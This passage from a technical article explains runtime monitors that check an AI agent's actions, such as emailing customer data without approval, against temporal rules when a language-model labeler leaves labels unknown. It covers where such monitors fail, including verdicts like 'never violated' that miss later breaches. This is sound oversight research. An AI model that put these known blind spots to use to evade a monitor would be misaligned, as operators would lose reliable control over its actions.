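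It is fair to assume correct and consistent reports from a server that logs its own transactions, but this is a much stronger assumption for a language model. A model that reads "should be fine, I think" may answer "true" on one attempt and "false" on the next. If a second labeler can overrule the first, any verdict that relied on the overruled label may change. Letting the second labeler fill in only unknown labels preserves the formal guarantee, but a wrong label can still produce a wrong verdict.

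### Computing the values

The program evaluates Rule A by filling in its table. It creates one row for each part of the rule, starting with the smallest, and one column for each call, plus a column for later calls. It fills the rows for past operators from left to right and those for future operators from right to left, so each cell depends only on values already in the table. For example, G p at call 3 is the minimum of p at call 3 and G p at call 4. In the column for later calls, every proposition is unknown, and the program can safely enter U for any formula that begins with Y.

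A rule with m parts and a run of n calls thus require m × (n + 1) cells, each taking a small fixed amount of work. Rule A has 7 parts, so the example run takes 56 cells. Basin and colleagues likewise use dynamic programming to obtain a polynomial-time method for rules built from plain propositions, including rules with time limits.

Their online version avoids recomputing the table whenever something arrives. It stores the value of each part at each position in a graph, with links to the larger parts that depend on it, and passes definite values upwards. Suppose that after call 7 someone phones the manager, who confirms the approval at call 2. The monitor then makes the following updates:

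1. The label a at call 2 changes from U to true.
2. O a becomes true at calls 2, 3 and 4.
3. The implication at call 3 becomes true.
4. G becomes true at call 1, and the monitor reports that Rule A holds.

If the manager denies having approved, "false" passes up the same path to the top. The order in which labels arrive doesn't affect the result, so a slow labeler can finish several calls late.

While a value is unknown, the graph also shows why. After call 7, only the label a at call 2 remains in Rule A. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, observe that the stored formulas identify the causes of the uncertainty, which a monitor can use to choose a label to request.

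### Rules that compare data

Evaluation becomes harder when a rule has to compare data from different events. Rule A accepts any approval, even one that concerns another customer. A stricter rule would require an approval with the same customer identifier as the email. The logic of Basin and colleagues can express this with the freeze quantifier, which stores a value from one event for comparison with others. Their example is a bank's rule that a customer who makes a transaction above $2,000 must make no other transaction for three days.

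With this operator, deciding whether a rule has a given definite value is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it using memory polynomial in the input size, but the problem is as hard as any that polynomial memory can solve, and no polynomial-time method is known. The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every p there is a q such that …", into rules on one tiny run in which a field holds 0 at one event and 1 at another. "There is a value for q" becomes "at one of these two events, store the field", and "for every value of p" becomes "at each of these two events, store the field", so evaluating the rule determines whether the formula is true.

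The run in this proof has only four positions, and every label that matters is known. The difficulty therefore comes from nesting many stored values in one rule, not from missing labels. With k stored values, a simple table might need a separate set of rows for each combination, up to n^k sets in a run of n calls. That is manageable when k is 1 or 2, so a rule that stores a single customer identifier is far from the worst case.

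Basin and colleagues compared monitoring with stored data and with plain propositions, running a prototype on a desktop computer with banking rules and artificial logs that each covered 60 seconds. With stored data, the prototype kept up with hundreds of events per second, but for the more complex rules the running time rose steeply when events arrived out of order. With plain propositions, it handled several thousand events per second, its running time grew only linearly with the event rate, and arrival order had little effect. An agent that makes a call every few seconds stays far below both rates, so a language model used as the labeler would take much more time than the logic.

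Computing a rule's value from the values of its parts loses some precision, because the result can be U even when every way of filling in the missing labels gives the same verdict. Bollig's definition requires a monitor to give a definite verdict whenever the observations imply one, so a monitor that meets it would already have decided in such a case.

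## Checking every way of filling in the unknown labels

Suppose a company requires the legal department's approval for an email that contains customer data, and a manager's approval for any other email. The agent has both approvals when it sends an email, and the labeler abstains on c. The email is permitted whether c is true or false. A monitor that uses Kleene's tables may still return U, depending on how a developer wrote the rule. In the table below, "legal" means that the legal department has approved the email, and "manager" means that the manager has approved it.

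| Approvals given, c unknown | (c ∧ legal) ∨ (¬c ∧ manager) | (c → legal) ∧ (¬c → manager) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | U | true | true |
| neither | false | U | false |
| legal only | U | U | depends on c |

The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary two-valued logic. When both approvals are given, each side of the "or" in the first formula is U, and "U or U" is U. Kleene's tables combine values without tracking where they came from, so they don't account for the fact that c and ¬c can't both be false. The second formula gives the correct verdict in this case but misses the clear violation when nobody has approved anything.

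Adding "legal ∧ manager" to the first formula as a third alternative repairs every row without changing the rule's meaning. A developer can do the same for any rule without temporal operators by listing every minimal combination of labels that makes the rule true and joining them with "or", though the list can be exponentially long.

Temporal operators can hide the same problem. Basin and colleagues give the example G(p ∧ F ¬p), which requires p to be true at every call and also false at some call. No run satisfies it, so an LTL3 monitor returns false before the first call. Kleene evaluation returns U until it reaches a call where p is definitely false, and if there is no such call, it returns U forever. The value can still be U after the run ends. This happens if p is true at every call except the last, where it is unknown, even though the formula could hold only if p were both true and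 false at that call.

Basin and colleagues accept this loss. A monitor that gives a verdict as soon as every possible run leads to the same one must determine whether a rule is satisfiable, meaning that at least one run obeys it. No algorithm can do that for their logic, which includes exact time limits. Algorithms exist for plain LTL, but *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every label is known.

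### All-completions evaluation

A completion replaces every unknown label in a run by true or false. All-completions evaluation returns

- **true** if every continuation of every completion satisfies the rule,
- **false** if no continuation of any completion satisfies it,
- **?** otherwise.

The idea comes from model checking, which examines a graph of all the states a system can reach before the system is run. Such graphs are often too large to build in full. In 1999 Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, allowed a state to label a proposition "unknown" and evaluated rules on the resulting graph with Kleene's tables. A year later, in *Generalized Model Checking*, they observed that this method returns "unknown" more often than it should. For example, if q is true and p is unknown, "q and (p or not p)" comes out unknown, even though it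 is true whether p is true or false. Their "thorough" semantics returns "unknown" only if one way of filling in the unknown labels satisfies the rule and another violates it.

Godefroid and Piterman, in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, illustrate the benefit with a small program. It sets x to 1 and y to 0, then replaces x by 2·f(x) and y by f(y), where f is an unspecified function, and then resets both. The rule requires that y is odd at the second step, and that at every step x is odd or y is even. At the second step x is even, and y could be odd or even. If y is odd, the program breaks the second half of the rule, and if y is even, it breaks the first. The program therefore violates the rule whatever f returns, but Kleene evaluation returns "unknown". Godefroid and Piterman note that standard verification tools would analyse the code of f, which takes a lot of computation and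 may never finish.

Checking every completion is more precise but takes more computation. Even for rules without temporal operators, deciding whether some completion satisfies the rule is NP-complete. For LTL on a graph with unknown labels, Godefroid and Piterman prove the problem 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the rule, correcting a lower figure in the paper from 2000. Much of this complexity comes from the graph's branches, because a completion must fix one value for each state, and that value must work for every path through the state. If each path may have its own completion, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

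A monitor's problem is easier because it checks only one path, the run itself. A procedure that searches for a continuation satisfying the rule can guess the missing labels as it goes, so the problem remains in PSPACE, as it is when every label is known.

### When Kleene evaluation loses nothing

For rules A, B and C, Kleene evaluation on a finished run gives the same answer as all-completions evaluation, so the extra work is unnecessary. The answers agree because no proposition occurs both positively and negatively in the same rule. An occurrence is negative if it stands under an odd number of negations, counting the left side of "→" as one negation, and positive otherwise. In all three rules, s and c occur only negatively, while a and g occur only positively.

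The reason lies in a theorem of Bruns and Godefroid, which obtains the Kleene value from two ordinary two-valued evaluations:

1. Rewrite the rule so that "not" appears only directly before propositions.
2. Treat "not p" as a proposition of its own, much as the record format of Ferrando and Malvone does.
3. Evaluate the rule pessimistically, with every unknown set to false, including the unknown "not p".
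4. Evaluate it again optimistically, with every unknown set to true.
5. The Kleene value is true if the pessimistic result is true, false if the optimistic result is false, and U otherwise.

If a rule contains both p and "not p", the pessimistic evaluation makes both false when p is unknown, which is impossible in a real run. This is why Kleene evaluation misses a definite verdict on the two-approvals rule. If the rule contains only one of the two, the pessimistic labels describe a possible completion. For Rule A, this completion makes every unknown a false and every unknown s and c true. The optimistic labels describe the opposite completion. When the Kleene value is U, the pessimistic completion violates the rule and the optimistic one satisfies it, so no method could give a definite verdict.

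For Rule A at the end of the example run, the manager refuses at call 2 in the pessimistic completion and approves in the optimistic one, so the U is justified.

On an unfinished run, the argument needs a separate column for each future call. The previous section used a single column for all later calls, which can be slightly less precise. When an approval occurs, for instance, F Y a is already certain for any run that continues, but the single column leaves it at U.

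A developer can check the condition by reading the rule. Rules that treat customer data one way and all other data another way usually fail it, because they contain both c and ¬c. A rule that fails the condition can still produce a verdict. For example, the second formula for the two-approvals rule fails it but returns true when both approvals have been given.

### Following both transitions

For rules that fail the condition, a program could try all completions one by one, but twenty unknown labels already give 1,048,576 of them. It is cheaper to run the LTL3 machine, because many completions lead to the same state. The monitor keeps a set of states instead of a single one:

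1. Begin with the set that contains only the machine's start state.
2. At each call, list every full assignment of labels that agrees with the known ones. There is one assignment if nothing is unknown, and there are 2^k if k labels are unknown.
3. From each state in the current set, follow the transition for each of these assignments. The states reached form the new set.
4. Return "true" if every state in the new set outputs true, "false" if every state outputs false, and "?" otherwise.

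A state belongs to the set exactly when some way of filling in the run's unknown labels leads to it. Each state's output covers every continuation, so requiring the outputs to agree is the same as applying the definition of a definite verdict given above. Godefroid and Piterman use the same technique in a proof, where they alter an automaton so that it guesses a full set of labels at each position where some are unknown.

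The LTL3 machine for Rule B, which requires an approval at the call just before each customer-data email, has three states. A "data email" is again a call where s and c are both true. The table leaves out calls that are both a data email and an approval, since the example run has none.

| State | Next, on an approval | Next, on a data email | Next, on any other call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
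| not ready (start) | ready | breached | not ready | ? |
| ready | ready | not ready | not ready | ? |
| breached | breached | breached | breached | false |

The monitor processes the example run as follows.

| Call | Labels that matter | Set of states afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none true | not ready | ? |
| 2 | a unknown | not ready, ready | ? |
| 3 | s, c true | breached, not ready | ? |
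| 4 | none true | breached, not ready | ? |
| 5 | a true | breached, ready | ? |
| 6 | s, c true | breached, not ready | ? |
| 7 | none true | breached, not ready | ? |

At call 2 the set splits into "ready" and "not ready". The email at call 3 changes "not ready" to "breached" and "ready" to "not ready", so the set still has two members. If there had been a clear refusal at call 5, the email at call 6 would have left only "breached" in the set, and the monitor would have returned false.

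Kleene evaluation gives the same verdicts here because Rule B passes the polarity test. The methods differ on the two-approvals rule. The machine for that rule needs only two states, "permitted so far" and "breached". When both approvals are in, both values of c lead back to "permitted so far", so the set of possible states still contains only one state. The developer's wording no longer matters, because equivalent formulas produce the same machine once its equivalent states have been merged.

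With m states and k unknown labels at a call, the monitor makes at most m × 2^k look-ups. It stores one bit per state, however long the run is. For Rule B, a call with s, c and a all unknown takes at most 24 look-ups. But m can be very large for a long rule. A monitor that tracks the nondeterministic automata instead of the full machine can also handle unknown labels, since each unknown label only adds successors to sets the monitor already keeps.

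The program cannot apply a late label directly to the current set. Suppose that after call 7 the manager confirms by phone the approval at call 2. The set "breached, not ready" does not show which state depended on which answer, so the program has to return to the set stored after call 1 and replay the run from there. The graph that Basin and colleagues use accepts such a late label directly.

The other limit arises if a developer computes all possible sets in advance and merges those that always give the same verdicts. This would merge "breached, not ready" with "not ready", since both give "?" now and turn false at the next unapproved data email. The merged set would lose the first set's record that the agent may already have broken the rule.

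### Two unknown labels about one fact

The algorithm assumes that each unknown label is independent of the others, which is not always true. Suppose the agent emails the same file twice under the two-approvals rule, and the labeler cannot tell whether the file contains customer data. The first email has only the legal department's approval, and the second has only the manager's. If the file contains customer data, the second email broke the rule, and if it does not, the first one did, so the agent has certainly broken the rule once.

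The set-of-states monitor returns "?" instead. After the first email, its set contains "permitted so far", reached if c is true, and "breached", reached if c is false. At the second email, it again tries both values of c from each state. If c is false this time, "permitted so far" stays unchanged, but that path requires the same file to contain customer data in the first email and none in the second.

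If the monitor treats linked unknown labels as independent, it also checks combinations of labels that cannot occur. A definite verdict is still sound, because a verdict that holds for every combination checked also holds for every possible one. However, the monitor may fail to reach a definite verdict where checking only the possible combinations would have given one.

To keep the link, the monitor can store each state with the value it assumes for the file. After the first email, it stores "permitted so far, c true" and "breached, c false". The second email changes the first pair to "breached, c true" and leaves the other breached, so both pairs give the verdict false. With j such shared facts, the monitor may need up to m × 2^j pairs, and it can drop a fact once no later call can depend on it.

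### Variables in place of U

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) generalizes this method. Its rules are equations that compute output sequences from input sequences, and the values may be numbers as well as true and false. The monitor gives each missing input its own variable. At each step, it adds the new equations and readings to those it already has, then uses a constraint solver to check whether the verdict could still be true and whether it could still be false. If only one is possible, the monitor reports that verdict.

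In the example of the file sent twice, a single variable x stands for "the file contains customer data". The first email is permitted only if x is true and the second only if x is false. The solver finds no value of x that permits both, so the monitor reports a violation.

In the paper's opening numerical example, the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The program updates a running total by adding the newest reading and subtracting the one that drops out. A monitor that tracks only ranges computes a total between 12 and 20, so it cannot determine whether the limit is exceeded. If the monitor represents the missing reading as a variable, the addition and later subtraction of that reading cancel, and the total is exactly 16, which violates the limit. A limit on an agent's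 total spending over its last three purchases would have the same form.

The monitor also accepts assumptions, which are constraints that its user believes always hold. One example is that the same file always has the same value of c, and another is that the missing reading is between 1 and 5, inclusive. Assumptions rule out completions, so they can turn "?" into a definite verdict. A false assumption may rule out the completion that matches the facts, and then the verdict can be wrong.

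If a labeler marks the first copy of the file "true" and the second "false", no way of filling in the unknown labels satisfies the assumption, so the solver finds both verdicts impossible. A program should report this as a conflict between labels rather than as a verdict on the agent.

Kallwies and colleagues tested the method on recorded car-emission tests and on a heart trace of 2,700 readings containing 14 heartbeats. When emission readings were imprecise, tracking ranges gave the same final verdicts as using variables. When readings were missing, neither method reached a certain verdict without assumptions. Once the user added the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little between readings, the symbolic monitor correctly determined whether the drive was a valid test, even with up to 4% of inputs missing.

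The difference was larger on the heart trace. The range-tracking monitor's verdicts became uncertain after the first burst of missing readings and stayed that way, while the symbolic monitor's verdicts were uncertain only around each burst. The symbolic monitor took an average of 25 milliseconds per reading on the emissions data and 97 on the heart trace, regardless of how much of the trace it had already processed.

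### When the memory stays bounded

Keeping a variable for every missing label would eventually fill the memory, so after each step Kallwies and colleagues replace the accumulated equations with a shorter set that allows the same current values. Whether this keeps the set's size constant without losing verdicts depends on the kind of data.

It does for true-or-false values. The monitor lists the combinations of values its current outputs could have, and encodes the list with a few new variables. A rule with m sequences has at most 2^m combinations. Suppose two values start out opposite, and at each step an unknown input flips either both or neither. The list always contains two combinations, (true, false) and (false, true). The monitor can therefore conclude that exactly one of the values is true, even if it never reads an input. The list plays the same role as the set of states in the algorithm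 above.

Linear equations over numbers also allow constant memory, because m totals never require more than m independent variables. This guarantee fails when a rule mixes numbers with comparisons. Kallwies and colleagues give an example with two totals built from the same unknown inputs, where each input is between 0 and 1. After n inputs, the possible pairs of totals fill a polygon with 2n edges, and an exact monitor has to store the whole polygon. Their fallback stores only upper and lower bounds for the numbers, which is sound but misses some verdicts that an exact monitor would reach.

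Assumptions about earlier calls can also make the monitor's memory grow, because it can discard a variable only when no later constraint will refer to it. Memory stays constant if assumptions refer back at most a fixed number of calls, but an agent may resend a file after any number of calls. A developer can avoid this problem by copying the file's unknown value forward from each call to the next, so that every assumption refers back only one call. The memory then grows with the number of files the monitor tracks, not with the length of the run.

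### Verdicts as knowledge

Bollig defines a monitor's verdict by what an observer knows, where the observer knows something if it is true in every execution compatible with the observations so far. The verdict is true if the observer knows that the rule holds, false if the observer knows that it fails, and "?" otherwise. This definition matches all-completions evaluation if the compatible executions are all the continuations of all the completions.

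Bollig's definition also uses a model of the system to exclude executions that the system cannot produce. In one example, a system emits the signal p forever unless an invisible error occurs, after which it eventually switches to the signal r. An observer who sees r therefore knows that the error occurred. Similarly, if the ticket system in the example run issues a receipt number only after writing an audit entry, a receipt at call 4 settles the unknown g. Kallwies and colleagues would call this model of the ticket system an assumption.

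In Bollig's setting, the hidden propositions are fixed in advance, whereas a labeler may abstain on c at one call and on a at another. The same definition of knowledge applies, because each record still determines which executions are compatible with it.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* separates uncertainty about the past from uncertainty about the future. Its logic, EDMon, has an operator D, for "determines". Dφ is true if φ holds on every continuation of the finite run so far, which corresponds to the LTL3 verdict "true". Other operators range over the errors that a channel may have introduced into the record, such as loss or corruption. A lemma in the paper states that the two kinds of operator commute, so checking every alteration and then every continuation gives the same result as checking them in the opposite order. The proof uses only the fact that alterations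 change the finite past and continuations change the future.

Completions also change only the past, so the same reasoning applies to them. The monitor can therefore leave the continuations to the LTL3 machine, which a developer builds before the run, and handle the missing labels with a set that it updates at each call.

The framework also lets us compare a marked abstention with an unmarked error. Suppose at most one event in the record may be corrupted, and nobody knows which. Rule A can then never become true, however many approvals follow, because call 1 might have been an unapproved data email. If the record instead marks the label of a at call 2 as unknown and every other label is reliable, Rule A becomes true at the next clear approval, as long as no data email comes first.

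## Telling a missing label from an unfinished run

Rule B requires an approval at the call just before each customer-data email. The set-of-states monitor returns "?" for this rule after both call 1 and call 3. After call 1, nothing has gone wrong, and the verdict is open only because the agent may send an email later. After call 3, the agent may already have emailed customer data without approval. An operator who sees only the "?" cannot tell these situations apart. The same is true of Bollig's monitors, which output a single "?" for anything the observer doesn't know, past or future.

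### Keeping the set of possible verdicts

The monitor's set of states distinguishes the two cases, since it contains only "not ready" after call 1 but both "breached" and "not ready" after call 3. The monitor loses this difference only when it reduces the set to one of three verdicts. A developer can skip that step by assigning each state its RV-LTL verdict and having the monitor report every verdict that occurs in its current set. For Rule B, "ready" and "not ready" count as presumably true and "breached" as false. Rule C's LTL3 machine has only one state, so Rule C needs a machine with two, "entry pending" (presumably false) and "nothing pending" (presumably true).

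| After call | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |
| 2 | true, presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |
| 3 | true, false | presumably true, false | presumably false |
| 4 | true, false | presumably true, false | presumably true, presumably false |
| 5 | true, false | presumably true, false | presumably true, presumably false |
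| 6 | true, false | presumably true, false | presumably false |
| 7 | true, false | presumably true, false | presumably true |

After call 3, the possible verdicts on Rule A are {true, false}. Both are final, so no later call can remove either, and only the label at call 2 can determine which is correct. The possible verdicts on Rule B are {presumably true, false}. A later email without an approval would leave only {false}, but nothing the agent does later can rule out a breach at call 3.

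After call 4, the set of possible verdicts for Rule C is {presumably true, presumably false}. The email at call 6 leaves an audit entry pending whether or not call 4 wrote one, so the set shrinks to {presumably false}. Call 7 writes the pending entry, and the set becomes {presumably true}.

Other monitors for incomplete records can also produce such sets. In *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, Taleb, Khoury and Hallé replace each uncertain event with a set of possible events. They call the result a multi-trace and "lift" an ordinary monitor so that it can run on it. The solver-based monitor of Kallwies and colleagues would need four checks per call if it had four verdicts instead of two.

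### Whether waiting can help

Later calls may never reduce a set of two presumptive verdicts to one. For example, a rule might require an agent with approval to keep writing audit entries forever, and an agent without approval to eventually stop. If the approval is unknown, every call makes one requirement presumably true and the other presumably false, so the set never shrinks.

A developer can check for this in advance. Bollig calls a rule monitorable if, from every possible observation, some continuation leads to a definite verdict, and proves that a program can decide this by searching a finite graph. The same kind of search works on sets of states. Starting from the current set, the program looks for a sequence of fully labeled calls after which all the states in the set have the same verdict. From Rule B's "breached, not ready", one unapproved data email is enough, and "false" is the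 only verdict that all the states can share. From Rule A's "approved, breached", every call leads back to the same set, so further calls cannot settle the verdict.

Bollig calls an observation "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict. The example run becomes ugly for Rule A at call 3 because one label is missing. For Rule C, it is ugly from the start, even with every label present. Supplying the missing label would fix the problem for Rule A but not for Rule C, so an operator who is told that a run is ugly also needs to know the cause.

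### Six verdicts from three automata

Ferrando and Malvone use verdicts that distinguish a missing label from an unfinished run. In their setting, gaps come from propositions that a sensor cannot tell apart. The rover's camera may confuse a cut in a barrel with a rust stain, and its radiation sensor may confuse alpha, beta and gamma radiation. The developer groups each such set of propositions into a class. At each step, the record lists a class as known true if all its members are true and as known false if all are false. If they differ, the record lists the class as neither. A labeler that abstains leaves the same kind of gap for a single proposition.

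The monitor is an extension of the LTL3 construction:

1. Rewrite the rule so that "not" appears only directly before propositions. Then replace each p with "p is known true" and each "not p" with "p is known false".
2. Do the same with the negation of the rule.
3. Write a third formula, which states that neither of the first two holds.
4. Turn each formula into an automaton on finite runs, using the same steps as for LTL3. The three automata accept the runs that can still end up satisfying the rule, violating it, or leaving it undefined.
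5. Run the three automata side by side and read the verdict from which of them accept.

When every label is known, an infinite run either satisfies a rule or violates it, so two automata cover all cases. The third automaton is needed because a run with missing labels may not be enough to establish either. For example, if the rule is "the next call is an approval" and the labeler abstains on that call, the record doesn't establish whether the rule holds.

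| Verdict | Can still be satisfied | Can still be violated | Can still end up undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | no |
| false | no | yes | no |
| undefined | no | no | yes |
| never violated | yes | no | yes |
| never satisfied | no | yes | yes |
| ? | yes | yes | yes |

The other two combinations cannot occur. Every run has some continuation, so at least one automaton accepts. And if a run's verdict could still become either true or false, it could also become undefined if a later label is missing.

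Ferrando and Malvone treat only future operators, but Rules A and B are easy to restate. Rule A becomes "no data email until an approval", with the weak form of "until". Rule B becomes "if the next call is a data email, this call is an approval", plus a ban on data emails at call 1. On the example run, the monitor then gives these verdicts:

| After call | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
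| 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | never violated | ? | ? |
| 3 to 7 | undefined | never satisfied | ? |

"Undefined" corresponds to {true, false} for Rule A, and "never satisfied" corresponds to {presumably true, false} for Rule B. The six verdicts add no information for Rule C, because all three outcomes remain possible after every call. The sets of RV-LTL verdicts are more useful for this rule, since they distinguish a pending audit entry from one the agent may already have written.

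The verdict "never violated" means that the monitor will never be able to establish a violation, not that the agent will never break the rule. Ferrando and Malvone describe it as holding "from the monitor's point of view". Rule A has this verdict after call 2. If the manager in fact refused, the agent breaks Rule A when it sends the email in the next call, and the verdict changes to "undefined". An operator who took "never violated" as clearance would let that email through.

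The preservation result covers two of the six verdicts. If the monitor returns true on the record with gaps, a standard monitor with the full record would also return true, and the same holds for false. The result gives no such guarantee for the other four verdicts. The monitor can also return "undefined" when every way of filling the gaps would give the same verdict. For example, the two-approvals rule is written as (c ∧ legal) ∨ (¬c ∧ manager). When both approvals are in, the rule is satisfied whether c is true or false. If c is unknown, the monitor still returns "undefined" because it treats "c is known true" and "c is known false" as unrelated propositions.

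### The rover's two wrong verdicts

In the case study, the rover visits two barrels. At each one, there is gamma radiation and the camera image contains a cut. At the second barrel, the rover starts back to base, and it later issues a warning. The sensors cannot distinguish the propositions within a class, so neither the cuts nor the gamma radiation reaches the monitor.

| Property | Full record | Standard monitor, gaps read as false | Six-verdict monitor |
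|---|---|---|---|
| At some point the rover finds a cut and then gives a warning. | true | ? | never violated |
| At some point it meets gamma radiation at a barrel and then returns to base. | true | ? | never violated |
| At some point it finds no cut in a barrel and moves on to the next. | ? | **true** | never violated |
| No cut ever appears at the step after a barrel visit. | false | ? | never satisfied |
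| Gamma radiation never occurs at a barrel. | false | ? | never satisfied |
| The rover never returns to base without gamma radiation. | ? | **false** | never satisfied |

The standard monitor gives two definite verdicts (in bold), and both are wrong. It also misses all four definite verdicts that the full record supports. The six-verdict monitor avoids the two errors but still misses those four verdicts. Ferrando and Malvone suggest the rover could respond to an indefinite verdict from this monitor by taking another picture.

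### Paying to see more

An active monitor can automatically choose the classes whose members it will tell apart. Telling a class's members apart uses some of the monitor's limited resources and has a certain value. The monitor picks the combination of classes with the highest total value that fits within its resource limit, which is the knapsack problem. It computes these values from the structure of the rule. In one scheme, a proposition has a value of 1, "next" halves the value, "or" averages its two sides, "and" takes the larger, and "until" gives 30% of the weight to its left side and 70% to its right.

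Suppose separating cuts from rust uses 2 units of the monitor's budget and separating the kinds of radiation uses 3. For the rule about a cut followed by a warning, separating cuts from rust has a payoff of 0.7 and separating the kinds of radiation has none. With a budget of 2, the monitor uses the camera, which shows that a cut came just before the warning, and returns true.

A reactive monitor reallocates its budget at the end of each fixed-length time window, after removing the parts of the rule that are already settled and recomputing the payoffs. Ferrando and Malvone test it on the rule "no cut after a barrel visit, or no gamma radiation at a barrel", with a budget of 3. To find this rule violated, the monitor must refute both halves, but observing both classes at once requires a budget of 5. The reactive monitor first observes radiation and refutes one half, then switches to the camera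 and refutes the other.

The opposite order would have failed because the decisive cut would have fallen outside the camera's window. The monitor began with radiation only because the two payoffs were tied at 0.175 and its tie-break picks the larger class.

A larger test gives little reason to rely on payoffs of this kind. Ferrando and Malvone ran active monitors on 10,000 random rules and 100 random traces, a million combinations for each of four payoff schemes. The scheme above returned "undefined" in 1.69% of cases, compared with 2.97% for a baseline that gives no proposition special importance. Both returned definite verdicts in about 45% of cases. Ferrando and Malvone note that the choice of scheme should matter more when the scheme fits the application.

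The text that the manager sent at call 2 usually stays in the log, so the monitor can wait until a label turns out to matter and have someone examine the text then. The rover's monitor lacks this advantage because the rover must choose its sensors before the moment passes, without knowing which reading will matter.

### Naming the label to request

The formulas that the monitor of Basin and colleagues stores show which label that is. The monitor replaces everything it knows with true or false, and each symbol left over names a missing label and its position. For Rule A after call 7, the monitor can trace the uncertainty as follows:

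1. The whole rule depends on the implication at call 3, since the implication holds everywhere else.
2. At call 3, s and c are true, so the implication reduces to "O a at call 3".
3. That expands to "a at call 1, or a at call 2, or a at call 3". With a false at calls 1 and 3, only "a at call 2" remains.

The same procedure, with the results simplified, gives the following for all three rules.

| Rule | What remains after call 4 | What remains after call 7 |
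|---|---|---|
| A | a at call 2 | a at call 2 |
| B | a at call 2, **and** an approval just before every later data email | the same |
| C | g at call 4 **or** a later audit entry, **and** an entry after every later data email | an entry after every later data email |

Where the table has "or", a later event can take the place of the missing label, so the monitor can wait for Rule C, but where it has "and", nothing can replace the label. The label at call 2 is also the only one that affects two rules. If the answer is "approved", Rule A becomes true and Rule B returns to {presumably true}. If the answer is "refused", both are false. The monitor should therefore request the label of a at call 2. After call 7, asking about g at call 4 would waste money because that label no longer appears anywhere.

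When several labels are unknown, a program can try both answers for each one and compare the resulting sets of verdicts. Suppose the labeler had also abstained on a at call 1. Rule A would then depend on "a at call 1 or a at call 2", and a "yes" to either question would settle it. Call 2 is still the better choice because only its label affects Rule B, where either answer resolves the doubt about the email at call 3.

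The trial also filters out unnecessary queries. In the two-approvals case above, c remains in the stored formulas, but both trial answers give the same verdict, so the monitor does not need to query c.

### Waiting, asking and giving up

The set of verdicts and the remaining labels together give the monitor three options.

- **Wait** if no missing label remains, or if later calls can make it irrelevant. Rule C after call 4 is such a case.
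- **Request a named label** if nothing else can settle the question. The request should state the call, the proposition and the rules that depend on it, as in "did the manager approve at call 2? Rules A and B depend on this".
- **Report that the rule can no longer be decided** if the label is unobtainable, for example because the tool's output was lost and the manager doesn't remember.

The best time to request a missing label is often before the agent acts. After call 2, the set for Rule A is {true, presumably true}, and the missing label has done no harm. When the agent proposes the email at call 3, the monitor can compute the set the email would produce, {true, false}, and request the label before the email goes out. The monitor then requests only labels that affect a proposed action, which helps because asking a person takes far more time than a look-up.

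Ferrando and Malvone call "undefined" the worst of their six outcomes because it is final and gives no information about the rule. But it gives the operator a reason to stop waiting. If the monitor kept reporting "?" for Rule A, the operator would have reason to think the rest of the run might still resolve it.

Monitoring can continue even when a rule is undecidable. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, describe monitors that can evaluate a rule from any position in the run. If Rule A is evaluated from call 4 onwards, it becomes true at call 5, when the manager clearly approves. The operator can then record the email at call 3 as an open case and still have a definite verdict on everything after it. Like Bollig's, their monitors can also use a model of the system, which may supply a missing fact without any request.

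### Labels that arrive late

A requested label may arrive several calls after the event it describes. A monitor can wait for the label before processing any later calls, so that it handles everything in order. Basin and colleagues object that this can delay the report of a violation that the monitor could already detect. If the manager had clearly refused at call 5, a monitor still waiting for the label at call 2 would not yet report the email at call 6.

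Processing events as they arrive is practical when rules use plain propositions. Basin and colleagues compared their prototype with MONPOLY, an older and better-optimised tool that requires events in order. On these rules, the running times differed by a factor of less than five, but on rules that compare stored data, MONPOLY was up to a thousand times faster.

A late label can only shrink the set of possible verdicts for a given call, because it rules out some completions and adds none. When the manager confirms the approval at call 2, Rule A's set goes from {true, false} to {true}. A set-of-states monitor can avoid replaying the run by storing each state with the answer it assumes, as it does for linked labels. After call 3, it stores "not ready, if approved" and "breached, if refused" for Rule B, and it deletes one of the two when the late answer arrives. The monitor can drop an assumption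 once both answers lead to the same state, as they do at call 6 for Rule C's unknown audit entry.

The monitor also has to determine whether a missing label is still pending. In the distributed systems that Basin and colleagues consider, components number their messages and send occasional "alive" messages, so the monitor can distinguish a quiet period from a lost report. For a labeler, the record could mark each missing label as pending or abstained. A short wait is reasonable when a label is pending, but after an abstention the label should be requested again, perhaps from a different labeler.

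No marking is a fully reliable way to tell a missing label from a pending one, because a crashed labeler looks the same from outside as a slow one. In practice, the monitor can set a deadline and treat any label still pending after it as an abstention. If the label arrives later, the monitor can still use it, because a verdict of "unknown" did not commit the monitor to true or false.

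## When a labeler should abstain, and how abstentions add up over a run

The labeler in the example run abstained on the manager's reply at call 2. Whether it should have abstained depends on how likely a label would have been to be wrong, which a labeler can estimate in several ways.

### From a score to three labels

Suppose a language model reads "should be fine, I think" and gives a probability of 0.7 that the manager approved. A labeler that must answer returns true for anything above 0.5. A labeler that may abstain uses two thresholds, for example returning true at 0.9 or above, false at 0.1 or below, and unknown in between. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this "reject option" to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for not answering. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the labeler should abstain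 whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%, which gives the thresholds 0.1 and 0.9.

The two thresholds can differ, because some wrong labels hide violations and others only raise false alarms. A developer who mainly fears leaks would require stronger evidence for "approved" than for "not approved", and for "no customer data" than for "customer data".

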